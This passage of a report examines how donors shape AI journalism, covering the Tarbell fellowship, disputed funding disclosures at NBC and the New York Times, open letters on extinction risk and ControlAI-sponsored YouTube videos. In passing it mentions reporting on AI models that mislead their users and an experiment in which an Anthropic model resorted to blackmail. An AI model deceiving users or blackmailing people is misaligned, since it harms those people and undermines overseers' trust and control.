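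Other funders of AI reporting also choose subjects, and some do so to counter talk of extinction. Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* announced nine journalists as fellows for 2026–27, with up to $25,000 each. Pulitzer Center criticised technology companies for "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and promised to support reporting on AI's "real and current impact". Every fellow must also plan how to get the findings to policymakers and the communities affected. According to Pulitzer Center's *AI Accountability Network*, earlier fellows covered subjects such as the environmental impact of data centres and governments' use of AI in social welfare.

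The New York Post included this network among the programmes spreading the philosophy of effective altruism, but the network is a very poor example of one because it openly opposes extinction narratives. It does show how normal it is for a funder of journalism to have a view about what matters, and the Pulitzer Center states its view more bluntly than Tarbell does.

Research on foundation-funded news suggests that donors influence journalism mainly through the subjects it covers. Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright studied foundations that support international nonprofit journalism and found, in *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), that the foundations did not directly try to influence the content they paid for. But the money encouraged journalists to produce longer work in particular subject areas, away from the day's headlines, and to show that the work had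 an impact. Tarbell's reporting grants fit this description well. The fellowship fits it less well, because outlets such as NBC have other income and their editors can assign a fellow to breaking news.

### The hope of another year

Reporters who want more money from Tarbell can guess without being told that an attack on its donors might be unwelcome. Tarbell says it has paid for some fellows to stay in their newsrooms for a second year, which at current rates is worth at least $75,000 to each fellow. Freelancers can submit up to three pitches in a round and may want to apply again. Tarbell is in the same position with its own main donor, which supplied 89% of the money recorded in Trace.

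Fellows also have strong reasons to ignore Tarbell's wishes. Most want a permanent job in journalism, and editors hire for scoops and reputation, so a fellow known for going easy on a funder would be less employable. Extending a fellowship requires the newsroom's agreement as well as Tarbell's, so a fellow who pleased Tarbell but annoyed the editor would be unlikely to get an extension.

Self-censorship is hard to detect because outsiders can't distinguish a story someone decided not to write from one no one thought of. The way funded journalists cover their donors offers some evidence. Transformer, which depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, published the article about groupthink in the AI-safety movement, which suggests there is no general fear of offending the donor, at least there. But the criticism was mild and came from people sympathetic to the cause. An investigation into Dustin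 Moskovitz's Anthropic shares would be a harder test.

Former fellows who have moved to jobs that Tarbell doesn't pay for could now speak fairly freely about whether they ever held back, but neither Tani nor the Washington Examiner quotes any fellow on this.

### What the funded stories are about

In November 2025, the Washington Examiner published the only attempt to assess the fellows' work as a whole. It found that the 2025 class had written about AI safety and regulation, chatbots that might enable self-harm or eating disorders, and the danger that AI models pose to sensitive data. Other stories covered deepfakes and misinformation, cheating, bigotry in AI models, data centres' energy use, how AI could distort the historical record, and models that pursue their own ends while misleading their users.

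The list is probably accurate, but it doesn't support the article's claim that donors are shaping coverage of "their pet issue". Deceptive models are the only topic on it closely related to the donors' distinctive worry, that people might lose control of AI. The others are mostly present harms that AI-ethics scholars accuse the same donors of neglecting. The Examiner says many of the angles are popular with safety advocates in effective altruism, but offers no evidence that these advocates care more than other people about eating disorders or electricity.

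Nobody can check the Examiner's analysis either, because it doesn't say how many articles it read, how many fell under each topic or how it decided what counted as a story about safety. The placements had begun only in September, so it could have seen at most the first few months of the journalists' work in newsrooms. Most importantly, it didn't compare their articles with what other reporters were writing. Washington and California were fighting over AI laws that autumn, so any reporter covering AI would have needed to mention regulation at some point to keep up with the news.

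The Examiner discounts the fellows' few stories about useful applications of AI because the same fellows often wrote negative pieces too. Its example is the fellow at the *South China Morning Post*, who reported in October that a Chinese technology firm had used AI to make its research more efficient. A few days later, the fellow covered a study suggesting that flattery from chatbots could damage mental health. Most readers would see these as two ordinary technology stories. Hardly any journalist could meet a standard that counts positive stories only if the reporter never writes negative ones.

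Tani came to a different view of the fellows' output, finding work that was positive about AI as well as the scoops critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. His account is no more systematic than the Examiner's review, since he gives no titles or counts, but it does contradict the crudest versions of the accusation, that fellows write only horror stories or that they protect Anthropic. It is weaker evidence against the claim that donors favour critical coverage of the whole industry, because a donor who fears advanced AI would welcome criticism of every company that builds it.

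Tarbell's own list of favourites allows a small count that anyone can repeat. On its 2025 fundraising page for the general public, Tarbell named 12 stories it was "proud to have supported", a mixture of work by fellows and by recipients of grants. The table sorts them by headline alone, with each story in the first category that fits, in this order:

1. Extinction risk, if the headline is about a threat that could kill a large part of humanity.
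2. Company accountability, if it is about how a particular company behaves.
3. Policy, if it is about what a government does with AI or about AI.
4. Present harms, if it is about damage or danger from systems already in use.
5. Other, if none of these applies.

| Category | Stories | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | 1 | AI that could one day engineer a pandemic (*Time*) |
| Company accountability | 3 | Anduril's ambitions in Britain (Bureau of Investigative Journalism and Politico); an American AI company that dodged European fines (Solomon); OpenAI and child safety (The Information) |
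| Policy | 1 | A US agency's interest in Elon Musk's Grok (FedScoop) |
| Present harms | 2 | Security fears about AI agents (Fast Company); AI's energy use (*MIT Technology Review*) |
| Other | 5 | Two stories on how to test AI for safety (*Le Monde*, *Time*); better benchmarks (*MIT Technology Review*); gambling agents (*Wired*); a scientist who left the US for China (*The Guardian*) |

One of the 12 stories, about experts warning of an engineered pandemic, concerns something like extinction. A stricter count would exclude it, because experts can warn of such a pandemic without expecting it to kill everyone. A looser count would add the two stories about safety testing, a subject the donors care strongly about, for a total of three. Half of the stories are about company accountability, policy or present harms. None of the 12 headlines is plainly good news about AI, which is consistent with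 the grant rounds having no heading for benefits.

These numbers are too small to show much about Tarbell's work in general, and Tarbell picked the stories to attract donations. Its appeal was for "AI journalism that holds power accountable", which gave it a reason to feature investigations of companies. Headlines also conceal framing. A story about benchmarks would count as "other" whether it treated them as a technical puzzle or as the last defence against disaster. Still, the list is hard to reconcile with The Dossier's description of coverage that treats AI as "a slow-motion apocalypse". If Tarbell were selling fear of extinction, one would expect more of it in the stories it chose to promote.

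### How to run a fair test

A fair test would compare each fellow with colleagues who cover AI for the same outlet in the same months, because editors at *Time* and the *South China Morning Post* want different stories and the news changes from month to month. Suppose 30% of a fellow's stories are about safety and regulation. If 30% of a colleague's stories are too, the funding has made no visible difference to the fellow's choice of topics. If only 10% of the colleague's stories are, the difference needs an explanation.

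The researchers would need to collect every story in the period and publish their categories before counting. The people sorting the stories should not see bylines or funding notes, and at least two of them should read each story so that others can see how often they disagreed. They should also record which experts a story quotes and what remedy it suggests, since a donor's influence might appear there even if the topics were the same.

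Tarbell has enough fellows for the test. Researchers would need about 200 stories from fellows and 200 from their colleagues to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of stories about extinction, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. That is about 13 stories from each of the 16 fellows of 2025. In practice, researchers would need more, perhaps twice as many, because stories by the same reporter tend to be similar and so provide less information than stories by different reporters.

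If fellows wrote differently from their colleagues, that alone would not show why. Fellows might write more about extinction because Tarbell chose people who already cared about it, because the course persuaded them, or because they wanted a second year. Comparing them with finalists whom Tarbell narrowly rejected, and who went on to cover AI elsewhere, would help separate the fellowship's effect from the effect of selection. For fellows who were already journalists, researchers could also compare their work before, during and after the fellowship. A fellow who wrote about the dangers of AI all along was probably selected for that interest, while one who became noticeably harder on the donors once the payments stopped may have been holding back.

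The newsroom's total output also matters. If an editor gave all the safety stories to the fellow and let a colleague concentrate on product launches, the two reporters' work would look very different even though readers were getting the same mix of stories as before. A fellow's expertise could also influence the rest of the desk, which would change the outlet's coverage but make the two reporters look alike. To account for both possibilities, researchers could compare how each outlet's AI coverage changed after it took its first fellow with the change at similar outlets that never had one.

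Most of this requires only newspaper archives and the fellows' names, many of which are public. Comparing the fellows with rejected finalists would need Tarbell's cooperation, because only Tarbell knows who those finalists are and how it scored them.

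## Were the funding ties disclosed in the disputed cases?

Critics say that newsrooms failed to disclose funding ties in three pieces. NBC News added a disclosure to its story about OpenAI's subpoenas only after OpenAI complained. The *New York Times* reportedly published an essay about Anthropic without saying that an investor in the company had paid the writer earlier in the year. *Transformer* names its main funder on its website, but not in its article calling for the head of the chipmaker Nvidia to resign. Nobody has produced evidence that a funder altered any of these pieces.

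### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

The nonprofits that received subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) from OpenAI in its legal battle with Elon Musk told NBC News that the demands were too broad and looked like intimidation. Some of OpenAI's critics in the story came from outside the AI-safety movement. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a local charity, said her organisation had spoken out because of its interest in philanthropy, since OpenAI had built up its assets for a charitable purpose.

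The story also mentioned the Future of Life Institute, which had given Tarbell $150,000 in 2024, and Tarbell was paying the reporter. According to Tani, OpenAI's representatives privately pointed this out to NBC, and NBC "quietly appended a disclosure". Tani doesn't say whether the story already carried NBC's usual line about its fellow, which names Tarbell but none of Tarbell's donors. Either way, the story did not at first disclose that the institute had helped fund the programme paying the reporter.

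As far as the public record shows, OpenAI did not dispute the facts. Tani writes that the company was frustrated by who had paid for the reporting, not by the reporting itself, and he mentions no correction. OpenAI declined to comment to him. Critics dispute the company's reasons for subpoenaing advocacy groups, but its lawyer, Ann O'Leary, has openly defended the subpoenas. In remarks to the San Francisco Standard, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, she said the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them".

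The Standard's reporting was at least as critical of OpenAI as NBC's. It reported that the company suspected one small group, CANI, of a link to Musk because a firm called Tesla Place, LLC owned the house where the group's chair lived. The owners, an elderly couple, explained that the street used to be called Tesla Street. The Decoder described the suspicion as bordering on the absurd. If another newsroom covered the story in much the same way, Tarbell's money isn't needed to explain NBC's version.

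OpenAI still had a fair complaint. Its lawsuit was against Musk, and it suspected that the nonprofits were connected to him. By Nirit Weiss-Blatt's figures, most of the Future of Life Institute's money had come from Musk. Readers judging OpenAI's suspicion would have wanted to know that the institute had also given money to Tarbell, the reporter's sponsor. The link was weak, because the gift was a small part of Tarbell's income and came before the fellow joined NBC, but one sentence would have been enough to disclose it. Tani made a similar disclosure in his own article, noting in brackets that Semafor had briefly employed a Tarbell fellow.

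NBC's added note may also have left out a larger conflict of interest. O'Leary said OpenAI wanted to know whether its critics' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors". Most of Tarbell's money came from Coefficient Giving, whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Bad publicity for OpenAI could help Anthropic, at least slightly. Tani describes a disclosure only about the Future of Life Institute and doesn't report that OpenAI asked for anything more.

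Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, told Tani it was "telling" that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting "instead of addressing the factual findings". He is right that who pays a reporter doesn't determine whether a story is true. But OpenAI's complaint was about what NBC had told its readers, and NBC evidently thought the complaint had enough merit to change the page.

### Jasmine Sun's essay on Anthropic

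In late November 2026 ZeroHedge, a financial blog with a reputation for conspiracy theories, made a similar complaint about the *New York Times*. The Times had just hired Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco writer with a newsletter on AI and Silicon Valley culture. ZeroHedge accused the paper of hiding from readers that Sun had taken $50,000 from the Omidyar Network, which owns shares in Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised the complaint in *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026).

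The payment, or at least the offer of it, is real. Omidyar Network (2026) announced on 15 January that Sun was one of nine journalists in its new class of Reporters in Residence. The advertisement for that class, *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*, offered $8,000 a month from mid-January to mid-July and $2,000 for travel. The total is $50,000, which matches ZeroHedge's figure.

Sun had disclosed the residency publicly. In June she thanked the programme by name on her newsletter's introductory page, along with paying subscribers and Emergent Ventures, a grant scheme run by the economist Tyler Cowen. She wrote there that she worked "without any external editorial oversight" and didn't consider herself part of any camp, including AI critics, effective altruists and technology enthusiasts.

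According to 凤凰网, the Times announced on 17 November that Sun would write a weekly AI newsletter and contribute to its editorials on technology. The next day it published her essay about a year of conversations with Anthropic's employees. She discussed what they believed about AI safety and whether the company could keep to its mission once it had public shareholders. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 the same day. *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026), a newsletter sent out that morning, confirms that Anthropic was due to set its price later in the day and begin trading that Thursday.

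The statement that the essay carried no disclosure comes from ZeroHedge and sites that repeated its story. ZeroHedge included no response from the Times, which may have an explanation.

If ZeroHedge is right, the Times left out information directly relevant to the essay. Omidyar had said in January that Sun would examine the "communities, values, and subcultures that drive the AI industry", which is close to what she wrote about. A year of conversations ending in November would also have overlapped with the residency, so Omidyar's money probably supported some of the work. Omidyar also had a financial interest in Anthropic. It bought its shares for $1.5 million in 2024, and they were worth over $55 million when trading opened. Its website says that it brought together a group of charitable investors in Anthropic and helps the company meet its social commitments. The essay was about whether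 those commitments would last, and someone reading it the day before trading began would reasonably want to know about these ties.

Some critics went well beyond the evidence. The conservative site HotAir used the headline *NYTimes: Ignore That Anthropic Funding Behind Our New AI Opinion Writer* (Strom, 2026), but Sun's money came from Omidyar, and no one has shown that Anthropic paid her anything. Anthropic didn't receive the $1.5 million Omidyar spent on its shares, because Omidyar bought them from the bankrupt exchange FTX.

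The essay's date is weak evidence that it was a favour to Anthropic's investors. Editors like to publish essays about a company when it is in the news, as it is during a large flotation. Banks also usually set the share price after weeks of collecting orders from big investors, so an essay published on the day of the flotation is unlikely to have changed it.

Omidyar replied to ZeroHedge that its residents have complete editorial autonomy, as its advertisement had promised. The advertisement also asked applicants to describe the stories they hoped to write in as much detail as possible, and it required residents to check in with Omidyar's team about twice a month. Omidyar could therefore choose reporters partly for their planned stories and informally persuade them during the residency, but nothing has emerged to suggest that it asked Sun to change a line.

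ZeroHedge also pointed out that Tarbell had funded Sun. Crosson answered that Tarbell had no part in the Times essay. Tarbell had paid for an August article by Sun about data centres, and that article disclosed the grant.

The article was very probably *No data centers in my backyard*, for which Sun travelled to towns in Wisconsin and Michigan to ask why people were fighting data centres. She attributed little of the opposition to fear of AI. Residents complained about noise, electricity bills, secret negotiations and politicians they believed had been bought, but she heard few complaints about specific harms from the technology. "It's not Skynet: it's the oligarchy," she wrote, referring to the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. She also found that data centres generally used little water and caused little air pollution, with some exceptions. One reader on the discussion forum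 Tildes, who thought the piece out of touch, called her work "fairly pro-industry". The article would have done little to help a network trying to spread fear of extinction.

### *Transformer* and the head of Nvidia

The Chinese summary of ZeroHedge's story also linked Tarbell to the brief downfall of Jensen Huang. Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI. On 9 November 2026, Hashim (2026) argued in the *Transformer* article *Jensen Huang should resign* that Huang's position was untenable. Three days later, Nvidia announced that he had resigned.

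Other events in those weeks explain the resignation better. The table draws on Hashim's article, Reece's *The fall of Jensen Huang* (2026), Kim's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Who Should Replace Him to Keep Nvidia Successful?* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29–30 October | The *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* report on Huang's ties to a woman who had been an executive at Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, and whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Huang tells Bloomberg that their dealings were "completely normal". |
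| 8 November | Huang admits that he was unfaithful to his wife. Nvidia's board promises an investigation and says it has confidence in him. |
| 9 November | Hashim calls on Huang to resign. |
| 11 November | The *New York Times* reports another affair, with a subordinate at Nvidia. The board accepts Huang's resignation. |
| 12 November | Nvidia announces the resignation. |
| 23 November | The board reappoints Huang, according to 凤凰网. |

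Nvidia gave no reason for Huang's departure. Kim, who has written a book about the company, thinks the two revelations made it impossible for Huang to stay and that the board probably feared more would follow. Hashim broke neither story. He wrote about the first affair after Huang had admitted it, relying on reporting by the *New York Times*, Bloomberg and the *Financial Times*, and the second became public two days later. Hashim expected that the board might keep Huang because he had no clear successor and the company had strong financial reasons to do so.

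Hashim argued mostly from ordinary business ethics and did not mention human extinction. An affair with a customer's executive is a conflict of interest, and under Nvidia's code of conduct, employees with such a conflict should withdraw from the decisions it affects. Hashim also thought investors could sue because Huang had told the public that the relationship was normal. In the worst case, he said, a spy might have manipulated Huang, but Huang should go even if the woman was an "ordinary civilian". This was prudent, because Reece, a software developer who reread the original articles in mid-November, thought the spying story looked weaker by then.

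Writers with no obvious link to safety donors reached similar conclusions. Bill George, a former chief executive of the medical-device company Medtronic, defended the board on national security grounds in *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros gets wrong* (George, 2026), published by *Fortune*. *Why Jensen Huang Should Not Be Reinstated as Nvidia's CEO* (Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian, 2026), published by *Time*, opposed his return. Both magazines work with the Tarbell fellowship, and a determined critic could treat that as a pattern, but these were opinion pieces by outside contributors about how to run a company.

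Claims of a campaign still spread. Reece mentions "conspiracy theories that this was a coordinated hit job", which he doesn't believe, although he found the timing convenient for Anthropic's IPO. He also offers a possible motive, which is that people who want tighter control of AI had reasons to be glad when Huang left. Huang championed open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Reece considers Anthropic the leading AI developer most opposed to them. Huang had also fought US limits on selling advanced chips to China.

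However, Anthropic's investors had a strong reason not to want a scandal that month. Hashim noted that the news had already hurt Nvidia's share price, and Patience reported that the data-centre companies Nvidia had helped to finance were finding it harder to raise money. An investor hoping for a good price for Anthropic's shares would have been very unlikely to choose the preceding fortnight to disrupt the industry's most important supplier.

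Evidence of a campaign would have to connect *Transformer* or its funders with the people who drove the story, such as the officials who suspected the Megaspeed executive or the reporters who uncovered the affairs. ZeroHedge, as summarised by 凤凰网, offers no such connection. It notes only that Coefficient Giving is *Transformer*'s main funder and that *Transformer*'s editor wanted Huang to go. If the board did take Huang back on 23 November, any campaign to remove him succeeded for only 11 days.

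Hashim's article has no note about *Transformer*'s funding. The publication's rules didn't require one, because neither Huang nor Nvidia is a funder. The article does name Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in which Moskovitz invested, but only alongside OpenAI's Sam Altman in a joke about how Huang treats his other customers. Few readers would have judged the argument differently if Hashim had added a line about Anthropic's shareholders.

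### What do disclosure standards require?

Published standards for nonprofit news mainly cover who funds the outlet. The Institute for Nonprofit News, a trade association, expects its members to name every donor who gives $5,000 or more in a year. Tarbell reportedly names those who give more than $10,000. Either threshold would cover the Future of Life Institute's gift. A list on a website satisfies this kind of rule, so *Transformer* meets the standard by naming Coefficient Giving on its ethics page, even though someone who reads only the Huang article won't see it.

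NBC and the *New York Times* are not nonprofits, and their cases concern individual writers, so the Society of Professional Journalists' code, a voluntary standard for American reporters, is more useful here. Under the code, journalists should avoid conflicts of interest, including apparent ones, and disclose those they can't avoid. NBC's original story did not meet this standard, as NBC more or less conceded by changing it. The Sun essay did not meet it either, if ZeroHedge described the essay correctly.

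The Times has also dealt with a similar problem in its opinion section. The columnist Nicholas Kristof left the paper to run for governor of Oregon in 2021. When he returned, the Times promised that he would either avoid writing about his campaign donors or disclose the connection. Semafor's *New York Times Kristof quoted former campaign donors in columns* found at least a dozen cases in which he had done neither. A Times spokesman said the donations "should have been made more clear to readers", and the paper's opinion editors began a review.

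Kristof's omissions were more direct than Sun's, because he wrote about the donors themselves, while she wrote about a company that her former funder partly owned. But his donors gave to a political campaign, whereas the residency provided Sun's personal income until about four months before her essay appeared. A newspaper that thinks its readers should know about campaign gifts would find it hard to justify not telling them about the stipend.

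Funders could prevent some of these disputes by making disclosure a condition of the money. Tarbell requires it for stories it funds, which is why Sun's data-centre article carried a note. The duties listed in Omidyar's advertisement for residents were publishing about one piece a month, attending a gathering and checking in with staff. They did not include telling readers who had paid, though a resident's contract may require it. Omidyar Network's *Reporters in Residence Program* lists 33 current and former residents, many of whom write about technology for national publications. Any of them who covers Anthropic will face the same question Sun did.

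A rule requiring disclosure of every tie would be impractical. NBC's usual disclosure names Tarbell. A fuller one would add the Future of Life Institute, Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz and his Anthropic shares, and perhaps Musk as a past donor to the institute. Hardly anyone would read all that, and the important tie would be lost among the trivial ones. A more practical rule would be to name any funder that appears in the story or owns part of a company the story is mainly about. Under that rule, NBC would have had to mention the Future of Life Institute, and the Times would have had to mention Omidyar. *Transformer* would have had nothing to add to its article on Huang.

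### What does a missing disclosure show?

When a newsroom leaves out a relevant tie, readers lose information they could have used to judge the story. The omission also suggests that the editors didn't know about the tie or didn't think it mattered. NBC's editors may well not have known, because the Future of Life Institute gave the money to Tarbell, not to NBC, and editors who trust a firewall have little reason to look up the donors behind it. The Times had less excuse, since Sun had thanked Omidyar on her website.

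An omission is more serious if someone deliberately concealed the tie, for example if a writer denied having outside funding when an editor asked, or if an editor deleted a disclosure from a draft. No one has reported anything like this about NBC or the Times. Sun publicly thanked Omidyar months before the essay, so she probably wasn't trying to hide the residency.

A missing disclosure does not show that the funder changed the story. NBC's added note did not alter the facts about the subpoenas or the nonprofits' complaints. A funder could also dictate every word of an article that honestly disclosed the funding. At most, a disclosure gives readers a reason to ask whether the money changed the story.

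Leaving out the disclosure hurt NBC. Its reporter had found that OpenAI was sending legal demands to small charities. Because the story lacked one sentence about the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI could object to it without disputing this finding, and Tani's article two months later was mostly about who pays the reporters.

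## Do safety groups coordinate messages through experts and paid creators?

Safety groups do coordinate messages, much of it in public. They organise open letters, put experts in front of legislators and film-makers, and pay online video creators to cover AI risk. In at least one case, the head of a campaign group helped write the script for a video the group sponsored, but nothing comparable has come to light in a newsroom.

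### The two open letters of 2023

An open letter is coordinated messaging almost by definition, because its signatories agree to sign the same text. The Future of Life Institute organised the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and the Center for AI Safety organised the statement on extinction two months later. According to Weiss-Blatt's figures in Techdirt, most of the institute's money had come from Elon Musk and most of the center's from Open Philanthropy. Musk signed the pause letter, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, signed the extinction statement.

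Some people who had not signed the pause letter signed the extinction statement. Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). The extinction statement is 22 words long and proposes no policy, which made it easier to sign. Its signers included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

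The organisers openly said they wanted to change the debate. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* aims to open up discussion of the most severe risks and create "common knowledge" of how many experts take them seriously. An announcement on a forum for effective altruists, *Statement on AI Extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, expressed hope that the statement would bring existential risk further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers respectable.

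The press did much to spread the message. The *New York Times* and the BBC both put extinction in their headlines, and *Time* soon ran a cover reading "The End of Humanity". Robert Wiblin of the careers service 80,000 Hours said that fears of extinction had "largely won the public debate".

The headlines surprised one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he wrote that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had read the statement as comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". The headlines were accurate, since the sentence he signed includes the word "extinction", but readers would naturally have assumed that every signatory thought AI could cause it.

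The pause letter had the same problem on a larger scale. For *Why They're Worried*, a 2023 paper written for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec interviewed a sample of the letter's early signatories, who approved the account of their views. Relatively few were mainly worried about a threat to humanity's survival.

Nobody seems to have counted how many prominent signatories depended on safety donors. Most of the best-known ones did not. Hinton and Bengio had won the Turing Award years earlier, and Hassabis ran a company that Google owned. Altman and Amodei were less independent, because Altman's OpenAI had taken $30 million from Open Philanthropy and Amodei's Anthropic had taken investment from Tallinn and Moskovitz. But by 2023 both companies were raising far more from other sources. Lesser-known researchers at groups that rely on grants are more likely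 to have been dependent, and checking each name against the grant databases could show how many were.

Organising a letter like this isn't deceptive as long as readers can see how it was arranged. The organisers published the text, the signatures and their own names, so readers had no reason to think the signatories had all come up with the same sentence independently. Secretly paying for signatures or hiding the organiser would be deceptive, but there is no sign that either happened.

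Later letters also exposed disagreements among safety advocates. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, an essay on the same forum, divides them into two camps over whether anyone should be racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. According to the essay, a key goal of a 2025 statement on superintelligence was to make the public aware of this split. Safety advocates would have had no reason to publicise the split if they had all agreed on one message.

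### Which experts do journalists quote?

Critics also say that the donors supply the experts whom reporters quote. The best test would be a count of sources in AI news, sorted by employer and funder. A count of British coverage, published in 2018 by the Reuters Institute at Oxford, found that about a third of sources came from industry, nearly twice the share from universities and about six times the share from government. But that count was published long before ChatGPT and the two letters, so it doesn't measure how often reporters now quote safety advocates.

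A new count would have to decide how to classify people who fit more than one category. The most widely seen extinction warning of 2026 came from company staff. Jacob Coxon's resignation post had over 110 million views on X when Axios reported on it. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. A study that sorted sources by employer would count Hubinger as an industry source, although his message is the one critics attribute to the donors.

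There is some evidence that safety groups supply experts. ControlAI (2026), a British campaign group that wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, says its work led to 18 media publications between December 2024 and January 2026 and prompted a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The witnesses included its own staff, two leaders of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Most campaign groups try to get their allies invited to hearings, and ControlAI published the names itself. But a Canadian who saw these witnesses agree might not have known that ControlAI had helped bring about the hearings.

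### The dispute over *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, reached cinemas in March 2026. In it, Roher, who is about to become a father, asks leading figures in AI whether this is a good time to have a child. Weiss-Blatt accused the film of false balance, or treating opposing views as equally credible when the evidence strongly favours one. She objected to it placing Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, beside Yudkowsky, whom she calls "an author of a Harry Potter fanfic". Yudkowsky has written Harry Potter fan fiction, but he has also worked on AI risk for more than 20 years.

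Weiss-Blatt names 19 of the film's interviewees. She groups seven with the doomers, including Tristan Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Five others, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, criticize AI's present harms and reject the focus on extinction. The rest are four leaders of AI companies, two AI enthusiasts, and Li. A campaign that controlled the film probably would not have chosen this cast.

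Her complaint about the structure is stronger. She says the gloomiest predictions come first and that Harris appears neutral between the camps, although his organisation had received the Future of Life Institute's grant for "messaging cohesion". The film also ends with his call to action and a code that sends viewers to a website. She adds in a footnote that Harris approached the producers after ChatGPT came out and that they chose AI as their next subject after watching his talk *The AI Dilemma*. Harris, an advocate, therefore helped inspire the film, though nothing she presents shows that he or the institute paid for it.

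Weiss-Blatt also lists claims that the film leaves unchallenged. Connor Leahy, whom she associates with ControlAI, says that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI. Max Tegmark and Senator Bernie Sanders have used the same line. She calls it false because laws on competition, discrimination and consumer protection already apply to AI. The line is defensible only if it refers to rules written specifically for AI development. Its spread is weak evidence of coordination, since people in a political movement often borrow each other's phrases.

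Another of her examples is an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models resorted to blackmail. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the safety group Palisade Research, tells Roher that the model learned to do this "on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers went through hundreds of prompts to get that result. But her third example, an alarming claim about data centres and drinking water, comes from the journalist Karen Hao, who criticises the AI industry but is not one of Weiss-Blatt's doomers. The filmmakers seem to have been too trusting of everyone. One reviewer Weiss-Blatt quotes thought the first half resembled "an overlong advertisement for the technology". The filmmakers do not appear to have answered her.

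### ControlAI's sponsored videos

The best evidence of coordination comes from online video. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a *Washington Post* investigation that the *Philadelphia Inquirer* republished in April 2026, describes how safety groups recruit popular creators. The *Post* disclosed in the article that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.

ControlAI paid creators because they could reach far more viewers than its own YouTube channel, whose videos drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. A single paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of *SciShow*, the science programme associated with the author Hank Green, drew 1.8 million with ControlAI as a sponsor. ControlAI counts 14 videos made with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers between them, though that total must include some people more than once.

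Rational Animations published the script of one video as *RA x ControlAI video what if AI just keeps getting smarter*, which says that one of the channel's writers wrote it with Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and chief executive. They adapted the text *The Compendium*, and ControlAI gave "extensive feedback" over several rounds. The video argues that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity through indifference, much as builders destroy an anthill. It ends by asking viewers to join ControlAI.

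This is fully coordinated messaging, because a campaign group and a media channel agreed on an argument, wrote it together and gave it to an audience the group could not reach alone. They were open about this, but the acknowledgement comes near the end of the video, so anyone who stopped watching early would have missed it. The narrator thanks "our friends at ControlAI" and says the group's support made the video possible. The narrator also says the subject "has always been important to us", which is plausible, because Rational Animations had made other videos about AI risk.

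A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong, where the channel also posted *RA x ControlAI video what if AI just keeps getting smarter*, liked the video but wished it had given general advice on what to do about AI risk. The commenter thought that tying it to one organisation made it more likely to end up "betraying people's trust".

The *SciShow* episode *We've Lost Control of AI* drew a sharper objection. fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) argues that "the video itself is the advertisement," not a programme that *SciShow* would have made anyway and in which ControlAI bought a slot. The essay doesn't accuse *SciShow* of concealing the payment. But a viewer who knows that a sponsor paid for a video may still assume that the programme chose the subject, as it would if the sponsor's business had nothing to do with it.

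The essay also notes that Green read out the Center for AI Safety's statement almost word for word but left out "extinction". The omission may have been meant to avoid putting viewers off before they reached ControlAI's website, where the word appears three times. Green may also have been reluctant to say something he doubted. He told the Post that he wants to show viewers a variety of opinions and leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Either way, viewers heard a milder message than the one ControlAI promotes.

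The essay wrongly says that the statement was not the one with several Nobel laureates behind it. Hinton and Hassabis both signed it, and both won Nobel prizes in 2024. The essay also quotes the YouTuber Carl Brown, who turned down ControlAI and suspects that it acts as "a propaganda arm of the AI industry". But ControlAI campaigns to outlaw superintelligence, and few companies racing to build it would want that from a propaganda arm. The essay's complaint that ControlAI's funding is opaque is more serious, because without a donor list no one can tell how much of the sponsorship money came from the donors named in the accusation.

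The Future of Life Institute has also sponsored *SciShow*. At the start of its description for *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*, SciShow says it produced the video "in partnership with" the institute and links to the institute's website. It doesn't disclose there what the institute paid or whether the institute saw the script.

### What other groups spend on creators

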